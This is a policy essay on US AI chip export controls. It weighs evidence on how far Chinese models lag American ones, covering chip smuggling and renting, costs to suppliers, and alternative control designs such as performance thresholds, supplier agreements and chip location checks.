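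CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 scored level with models only two months old. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper.

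CAISI estimates ability much as examiners do when they compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. Every 200 points of ability triple the odds of solving a given task:

ratio of odds = 3^(difference in ability ÷ 200)

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

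The difference varies greatly by subject. V4 solved 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Private tests are probably a better guide to a model's ability, because developers can train their models on public tests or very similar problems. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia chips it had rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the low scores.

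*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only cyber abilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it rests on fewer tests.

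| Measurement | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model against the best model overall, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against leading American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Its own V4 against the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

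These studies agree that the lag is a matter of months but disagree on whether it is shrinking. On cyber tasks, the gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling further ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported an Epoch estimate of 6 to 7 months, which is longer than Epoch's figure from May, though the two may not measure the same thing.

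Graylin and Rosenwasser have a stronger case if they start from 2022. DW, the German broadcaster, says China has gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind. Whether the gap has narrowed or widened over the past year depends on which test one trusts.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

AISI finished its comparison before it could test Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities.

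The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

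In the second test, K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

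The testers call the results preliminary. K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone. To measure the American models' full abilities, the testers also switched off their external safeguards, which are on when the public uses them. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. An ordinary criminal may therefore find K3 much closer in usefulness to an American model than the scores suggest, or even more useful.

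Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing. The joint assessment provides better evidence that the gap is real than that it is narrowing. K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, but by July it had not matched the large jumps that two American models made in April. AISI had warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open models would soon match those jumps.

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If K3's true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that one attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. But ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. On a real network, each failure would also give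 defenders another chance to notice the attack. The greater reliability of the American models is a real advantage in a contest between armed forces, but it is less reassuring to a small company with an unguarded network.

K3 looked much stronger elsewhere. It topped the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Users usually vote on whether an answer looks good and suits their purpose, not on whether the model can break into a browser. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A journalist could therefore have reported in July that China had almost caught up and in September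 that it had fallen behind again, even though K3 had not changed.

### Where China gets its computing power

Despite the controls, Chinese companies could legally buy good chips for much of the period since 2022, including Nvidia's H800 until late 2023 and its H20 until April 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so V3's success shows that a good laboratory could do a lot with chips the United States allowed, but it is poor evidence of what the laboratory could have done under a complete ban.

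Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the best chip controlled under American rules had 23.6 times the performance of the best uncontrolled one, and that the recent change in policy cut this gap to 3.54 times. The gap shrank by a factor almost exactly equal to the ratio between the H200's total processing performance (TPP) and the H20's. They also find that the performance of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, a 23.6-fold gap is about six and a half years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap is a little over two and a half.

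Chinese models are only months behind, so the hardware gap doesn't fully carry over to the models. A developer can link more of the weaker chips together, though this takes more money and electricity. It can also get better chips by other routes.

One of those routes was renting. Until November 2026, companies could read the rules as allowing it. The import figures for Malaysia and its neighbours show where the chips went but not who used them, so nobody outside the industry can say how much of China's AI ran on rented machines. Every measurement of the gap in the table was made before the new rule, while China could still rent.

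Smuggling is harder still to measure. In a June 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, sellers' claims and court cases. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, so the middle estimate would require nearly 30 operations of that size in a year.

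Chinese chipmakers have not met domestic demand. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He was defending his own agency's controls, but even twice that number would be fewer than the 500,000 advanced chips a year that the United States planned to let the Emirates import. By these figures, smugglers may have supplied China with nearly as many chips in 2024 as Huawei made in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips were probably better. Production has very likely grown since.

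Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. In November 2026, Ahmed relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had delayed releases for lack of chips. A developer trying to attract investors and customers has little reason to invent a shortage, though it may blame one for delays that have other causes.

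Beijing also contributed to the shortage by discouraging Chinese laboratories from buying the H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not in an all-out race to build the most capable AI. It could equally mean that Chinese leaders expect the United States to cut off supplies again and would accept slower progress now to avoid depending on American chips. In that case, the American controls were an indirect cause of Beijing's decision. Either way, the Chinese government and its laboratories have different interests, and a laboratory may be desperate for chips that the government does not want it to buy.

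### From fewer chips to weaker models

Epoch's estimates of training compute are the closest thing to direct evidence that Chinese developers use less compute than American ones. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as it used for V3 sixteen months earlier. Epoch puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times as many as V4 Pro, although it calls that estimate speculative.

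The shortage has held Chinese developers back less than you would expect from those numbers. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of GPT-5's total. K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150.0. Better training methods explain part of this. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that such improvements halve the computing needed every eight months. At that rate, six months of progress would reduce GPT-5's total to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and Moonshot used about a seventh of that.

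Something else must account for the rest. Epoch's estimates could be wrong, or Moonshot's engineers could be unusually good. Moonshot may also have tuned K2.5 to public benchmarks, or trained it on answers from American models.

American officials emphasise distillation. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns. If they are right, the narrow gap reflects how easily rivals can query American models in bulk more than it reflects the effect of chip controls. Chinese developers would also be able to follow closely but find it harder to overtake, since they need a model to copy. However, developers everywhere publish methods and learn from each other's models, and the accusation does not establish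 how much of any model's ability came from copying.

Besides limiting training, a shortage of chips makes it harder for a company to run experiments and serve customers, and benchmarks measure neither. Two developers with equally good models would look identical in every study in the table, even if one could run far more copies, an advantage Patel stressed to Huang. So the controls may have achieved more than the gap between models shows. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the gap could grow if American developers use AI to speed up their research, which also takes a lot of computing power.

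### What the controls have cost American companies

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful study of the cost to suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues matched American suppliers with their Chinese customers, then compared those whose customers came under export controls with those whose customers did not.

In the weeks around an announcement, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than movements in the wider market would explain. That was an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. The study found no sign that they moved their supply chains home or to friendly countries.

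Even a narrow "small yard" rule can affect other customers, because a company that can't be sure which buyers are safe may give up harmless ones too. The actual restriction is then wider than the written one, and no official estimate of the rule's burden includes the cost of this extra caution.

The $130 billion figure doesn't measure the cost of the AI controls, though. It is based on share prices, which reflect investors' expectations, and those can be wrong. Many of the controls in the study applied to other technologies. The study also covers a period before demand for AI chips outran supply, whereas a company that loses a Chinese order for an H100 today can probably sell the chip to someone else.

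Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China. After the US government required a licence to export it there, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025 for stock and supply commitments it could no longer use. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. AMD, whose comparable chip also needed a licence, warned of charges of up to $800 million. These are the companies' own figures, and lost sales are larger than lost profits. Fewer chips would have been wasted if the government had decided earlier, since it had let Nvidia design and sell the H20 under its published thresholds for more than a year before requiring a licence.

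Economists have studied which goods are worth restricting at such a cost. In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Alekseev and Lin model a government that gives up some of the gains from trade to weaken a possible enemy's forces. In their model, the case for restricting a good grows with how much of it ends up serving the military, including as an input to other things the military buys, and weakens as the damage to the civilian economy grows. Officials can use these two factors to rank goods, rather than considering only whether soldiers use them. Steel, for example, might matter more than uniforms because it goes into so many weapons, but it also goes into so many civilian products that a ban would severely damage the civilian economy.

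Advanced AI chips are hard to place on such a scale. Armed forces probably use a small share of them today, which is a reason not to ban sales to all buyers. People who expect AI to decide future wars would reply that past purchases are a poor guide. The model is useful for organising this disagreement, but it still requires a forecast of AI's military importance.

None of these figures includes the buyers' losses. A Chinese university that trains a smaller medical model than planned because of the controls has no shareholders to report that loss to.

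### What OpenRouter's figures measure

Opponents of the controls also blame them for a loss of influence. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models carried under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic at the end of 2024, and that by 2026 their share of usage "among the top models" had reached about 61%. They suggest that the controls may have contributed to this by forcing Chinese companies to build cheap models and give them away.

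OpenRouter lets software developers write a program once and send its requests to any of hundreds of models from different companies. It counts the tokens, or pieces of words, that pass through. The count leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic under their own contracts, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. The first two omissions probably make Chinese models look more popular than they are, and the third makes them look less popular.

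OpenRouter's customers are also likely to care more than most about price, since they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Chinese models are often far cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer who pays so little may let a program run for much longer, so a few heavy users can produce a very large number of tokens. If one company sends 10 million tokens to an American model for $100 and another sends 100 million to a Chinese model for $20, the Chinese model has 91% of the tokens and 17% of the spending.

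The 61% figure also covers only traffic "among the top models." If those models carried half of all traffic, the Chinese ones among them would account for about 30% of the total, and Chinese models further down the list would add to that. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't give the top models' share of all traffic.

Chinese models have clearly become popular with a group of developers who can choose freely. The figure doesn't show that most of the world's AI use is Chinese. It doesn't measure dependence on China either, because an American company can run DeepSeek's published weights on Nvidia chips in Texas and keep the customer's payment without sending anything to China.

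### Which view the evidence favours

People who put security first can point to K3's failure on the hardest attacks, and to signs that Chinese developers have fewer chips than they want. This is good evidence that the controls are holding Chinese developers back, but much weaker evidence that they secure a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war, while the longest lag in the table is eight months. A supporter could answer that the lag would be two months without the controls, but would then have to explain why an extra six months justifies a ban that covers every buyer in a country.

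The New York Fed's study shows that the controls' costs are large enough to be worth weighing and that they extend to trade the rules don't restrict. But those who want officials to weigh security against commerce and science still can't complete the calculation, because the costs are in dollars, the benefit is in months of delay, and nobody has measured how many months the controls have gained.

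Supporters of wide sales are right that the controls have helped to create customers for Huawei. But the evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories could not have replaced Nvidia's chips in 2025, so unrestricted sales would have added a good deal to China's computing power. Beijing's response to the H200 also weakens the case for wide sales, because a government willing to hold back its own laboratories to avoid dependence will not let them become dependent merely because the United States starts selling again. Selling China more chips would not obviously reduce the appeal of its cheap open models either, and might make them better.

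AISI's estimate is most useful to supporters of open access and to Helen Toner, who wants governments to use the time before a dangerous ability spreads. For cyber attacks, that time now seems to be about four to seven months. If hospitals need 18 months to protect themselves, as in the earlier example, they would have less than half that. This is a reason to start on defences at once, and equally a reason not to shorten the interval by publishing the strongest models early.

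The rule on rented computing may provide better evidence. Ahmed cites a Bloomberg report of idle rental capacity in Asia, which could mean that Chinese customers are already leaving or that operators built too much. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If Chinese developers relied heavily on rented chips, they should fall further behind over the following year. But American companies and agencies are also trying to stop distillation, so even a much wider gap would not show which restriction caused it.

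## What a regime gives up under each design

Suppose a public university in Brazil wants to buy 1,000 H100 chips to run biology models, which its researchers hope will help them design a dengue vaccine. Someone could also use the chips to design a more dangerous virus, or the university could rent them to a Chinese company. The US government can ban sales to the whole country, restrict only chips above a certain performance level, or ask who will use them and for what. It can also keep the computing on servers where it can cut off the university's access, or agree with other supplier countries on terms and inspections. Real regimes mix these designs, but this section takes them separately to show what each one gives up.

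| Design | Harm it can stop | Legitimate uses it blocks | How people evade it | How fast it dates | Reversal | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by destination | A rival state's purchases | Everyone's in that country | Smuggling, renting abroad | Slowly, until the country makes its own chips | Quick on paper, but customers may not return | Foreign governments, by bargaining; courts rarely help |
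| Performance threshold | The largest clusters and training runs | Any work that needs the best chips | Chips built just under the limit, or many weaker ones | Within a year or two | Easy, by changing a number | Companies, mostly through public comments |
| End-use control with customer checks | Sales to known dangerous users | Work by buyers who can't document themselves | Front companies, split orders, a change of use after delivery | Slowly, if officials keep checking | One licence at a time | The applicant, mostly within the agency |
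| Revocable hosted access | Misuse that the provider can see | Research that needs the weights or that filters refuse | False accounts, jailbreaks, open-weight models | Within months, as open-weight models catch up | Almost immediate | Customers, as far as their contracts allow |
| Supplier agreement with inspection | Secret training and diversion to outsiders | Work in countries that stay out | New suppliers, smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips | Slowly, until another supplier appears | Slow, because members must agree | Member governments |

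### The university's request

If the United States banned sales to Brazil, neither the university nor a Brazilian weapons laboratory would get anything. A ban is the simplest design to enforce because customs officers need to know only where a shipment is going. Smugglers still get around bans, however. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A ban also doesn't stop a biologist with bad intentions in a country that isn't on the list.

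Brazil is one of the five countries added in November 2026. It is not under a ban, but the university would need a licence and could lose its chips because of the Brazilian government's record on export enforcement. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the university would not have needed a licence, since 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP and the limit for small orders was 26.9 million. BIS removed that exception with the rest of the rule.

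Under a performance threshold, officials judge a sale by the chip's performance, regardless of the buyer. The university could buy weaker chips instead, but it would need about 6,700 H20s to do as many calculations per second. The threshold therefore makes the vaccine more expensive without stopping a weapon, because some dangerous biology models are small.

Thresholds also go out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and that the EU's AI law lets officials update its threshold but gives no formula for doing so. To write one, officials would have to choose between two aims. The threshold should double every six months to keep covering only the newest frontier models, but it should halve about every eight months to keep covering every model with a given dangerous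 ability, if training methods keep improving at the rate estimated earlier. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ for the first aim or fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ for the second.

Under an end-use control, the seller checks the university's owners and partners and compares the stated project with its published work. The university would probably get its chips after a delay. But an academic address proves little, since *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists university acquisitions among the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that customer checks can uncover hidden owners before a sale but can't monitor the buyer afterwards.

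A more precise rule also takes more work to enforce. Avellar says BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and thinks even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. If officials can't process applications carefully, they will either delay them so long that the rule amounts to a ban or approve them with little scrutiny. A large cloud company can hire people to fill in the forms, but a dengue laboratory may give up on applying.

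Hosted access would spare the university the purchase. It could use an American developer's model, although in August Anthropic's public model was still diverting requests about virology and molecular design to a weaker model. It could also rent 1,000 chips in an American data centre and run its own models there. The data centre's operator could cut the university off at once, but would see much less of the researchers' work than the developer of a hosted model would. Checking users also reduces their privacy to some extent. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that after the June order Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

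The outcome under a supplier agreement would depend heavily on whether Brazil had joined. None of the five designs reliably shows whether a particular biology project is dangerous. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for several layers of control because people will get around any single one. For the university, the layers could be a licence for a named project, a check that the chips stay in Brazil, and screening by the company that makes the DNA it orders. Each would catch something the others miss, and the vaccine work could go ahead.

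### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The Secure Chips Agreement is the most developed proposal for a supplier agreement. Belfield would build it in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique number, and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. The registry records who is responsible for each chip. If one goes missing, the last recorded holder answers for it, and auditors make random checks.
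3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as location checks.
4. Members stop selling large quantities to countries that do not follow the safeguards of an international AI agency.

Auditors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 50 of the university's 1,000 chips had gone to someone else, an auditor who looked for 60 chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only five had gone, the chance would be about 26%. Such audits are therefore likely to detect a diversion big enough to help train a frontier model, but they could easily miss a small theft.

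In Belfield's design, the pressure to comply comes mainly from chips going out of date. A country that lost access to new chips would keep the ones it had but fall behind within a few years. Few ordinary buyers would notice the agreement, because the chips it covers make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Even if Brazil stayed out, its purchase of 1,000 of these chips might be too small for the members to restrict.

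Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could look as unfair as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some countries keep weapons that it denies to others. He wrote in 2024 that most assessments found little smuggling, but that looks optimistic given the newer estimate. He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Huawei could then sell to countries that the members refused to supply, although it currently can't meet demand even in China.

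Agreeing on inspections would take time. The International Atomic Energy Agency settled its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield would limit visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors might check only whether someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen racks. The registry could start much sooner, since governments could set it up without a treaty.

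### What chips can report about themselves

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Officials should not accept an industry's claim that a requirement is infeasible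 without checking it.

The most promising method measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A trusted server sends a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server calculates:

greatest possible distance = (reply time × signal speed) ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is therefore no more than about 400 kilometres away, and can't be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of where the chip is, because the network may have been busy.

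Tavenner reports that researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared several ways to locate chips and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

Avellar notes, however, that timed signals reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave a device with that key in Singapore to answer the server while the chip was used in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, which worked in small tests.

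Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore help enforce a ban on exports to particular countries much more than a rule on rented computing, which depends on information about the user.

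| Information | How soon it could be available | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Now | Private machines, and work split between providers |
| Whether machines are training AI | Now, if the operator cooperates | Disguised training, and what the model is for |
| A chip's location | About a year | Who is using the chip |
| Number of operations, counted securely on the chip | Five and a half to eight years | Whether the model is dangerous |

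The dates come from Ansari, except the one for location, which comes from Avellar. Programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to hide the training. Counting operations inside the chip is harder still. The H100 has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and operators can access them through the chip's software. Secure counters might take up less than 1% of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

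Ansari concludes that a treaty limiting training depends on the least mature tools, because it needs secure counters most. By the time these counters are common, better training methods might have cut the computing needed for a given ability about 300-fold, so a limit set today would miss much of the training it was meant to cover. Because no chip will resist every government, Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, though inspectors would have to examine the hardware to detect it.

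The bill leaves this follow-up to people. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill rules out any reading that would require a "kill switch". That reassures foreign buyers, who might otherwise prefer chips that Washington can't disable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the version a House committee passed mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move evidence. Belfield's random checks would avoid that problem.

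### Criteria that users can know in advance

A company or country can adapt to a restriction only if it knows what triggers it. Neither the classified criteria for reviewing models before release nor the November rule's list of five countries provides that information. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion. Singapore's government replied that it does not condone evasion and asked about "trusted access" for its companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Singapore would know what to do if BIS published the conditions for leaving the list.

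Secrecy protects some rules from evasion. Nvidia could design the H20 to fall just below the limits because BIS had published them, and a developer could tune a model to pass a published test. But a government can publish a standard without publishing the test questions. It might announce that it will review any model that lets a non-expert complete a specified kind of dangerous laboratory work, and show the tasks only to vetted reviewers. A government has less reason to keep secret the conditions it sets for countries, since a smuggler gains little from knowing that Malaysia has to share its customs records.

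### Emergency orders and expiry dates

Officials who learn that a model is helping attackers can't wait months for a hearing. They could act immediately if the law required a reviewer with access to the secret evidence to hear the company soon afterwards. The June order lasted 18 days, so a review after 30 days would have come too late, while one after seven could have ended the order sooner or confirmed that it was needed. Congress would probably have to create this review because the export statute largely excludes judges. HSF Kramer suggests that companies may get faster results by negotiating, but a private settlement doesn't give other companies a ruling to rely on.

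Avellar discusses using independent auditors accredited by BIS for routine checks, but no such system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid their auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would do better to assign them at random.

An expiry date can favour either trade or restriction. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended controls on listed companies to their affiliates. The restriction would return automatically unless BIS extended the suspension. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Because 18 months is a minimum, the ban would have no guaranteed end. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional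 push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that the bill would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which could make it harder for later administrations to loosen them. As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach both bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

Under a sunset clause, a restriction would end unless officials produced new evidence that it still prevented a particular harm. The time limit should depend on how quickly the restriction's design becomes outdated. A performance threshold may need review every year, while a ban on selling to a known weapons laboratory could safely last five years.

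### Guaranteed access for allies

The United States can write a rule alone much faster than it can negotiate one, but other countries then have less reason to help enforce it. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, when BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the tension the rule had caused with countries in the "second tier". Eighteen months later, BIS imposed new licence requirements on five countries whose customs officers it needs to catch smugglers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

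Under the Match Act, a third bill attached to the defence package, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over the sale of chipmaking machines to China. The administration would then impose controls on foreign companies. The threat of these controls may speed up an agreement, but the risk of weak enforcement would be the same.

Chicago Policy Review proposes a framework for access to hosted models under which each ally would know what determines its level of access, when the United States may restrict it, and what protects the ally from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would adopt common cyber security standards, report incidents, check users and limit onward transfers. The United States could, for example, promise foreign hospitals and power companies 90 days' notice, the same notice BIS gave existing data-centre operators in November.

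Such a promise weakens security, because a compromised customer could keep using a dangerous model for those 90 days. An exception for emergencies would solve that, but the promise would give an ally little assurance if Washington alone decided what counted as an emergency. Washington could agree to show its evidence to the ally's government within a few days. It could also limit immediate cut-offs to the accounts under suspicion, so that every hospital in the country wouldn't lose access because of one compromised power company.
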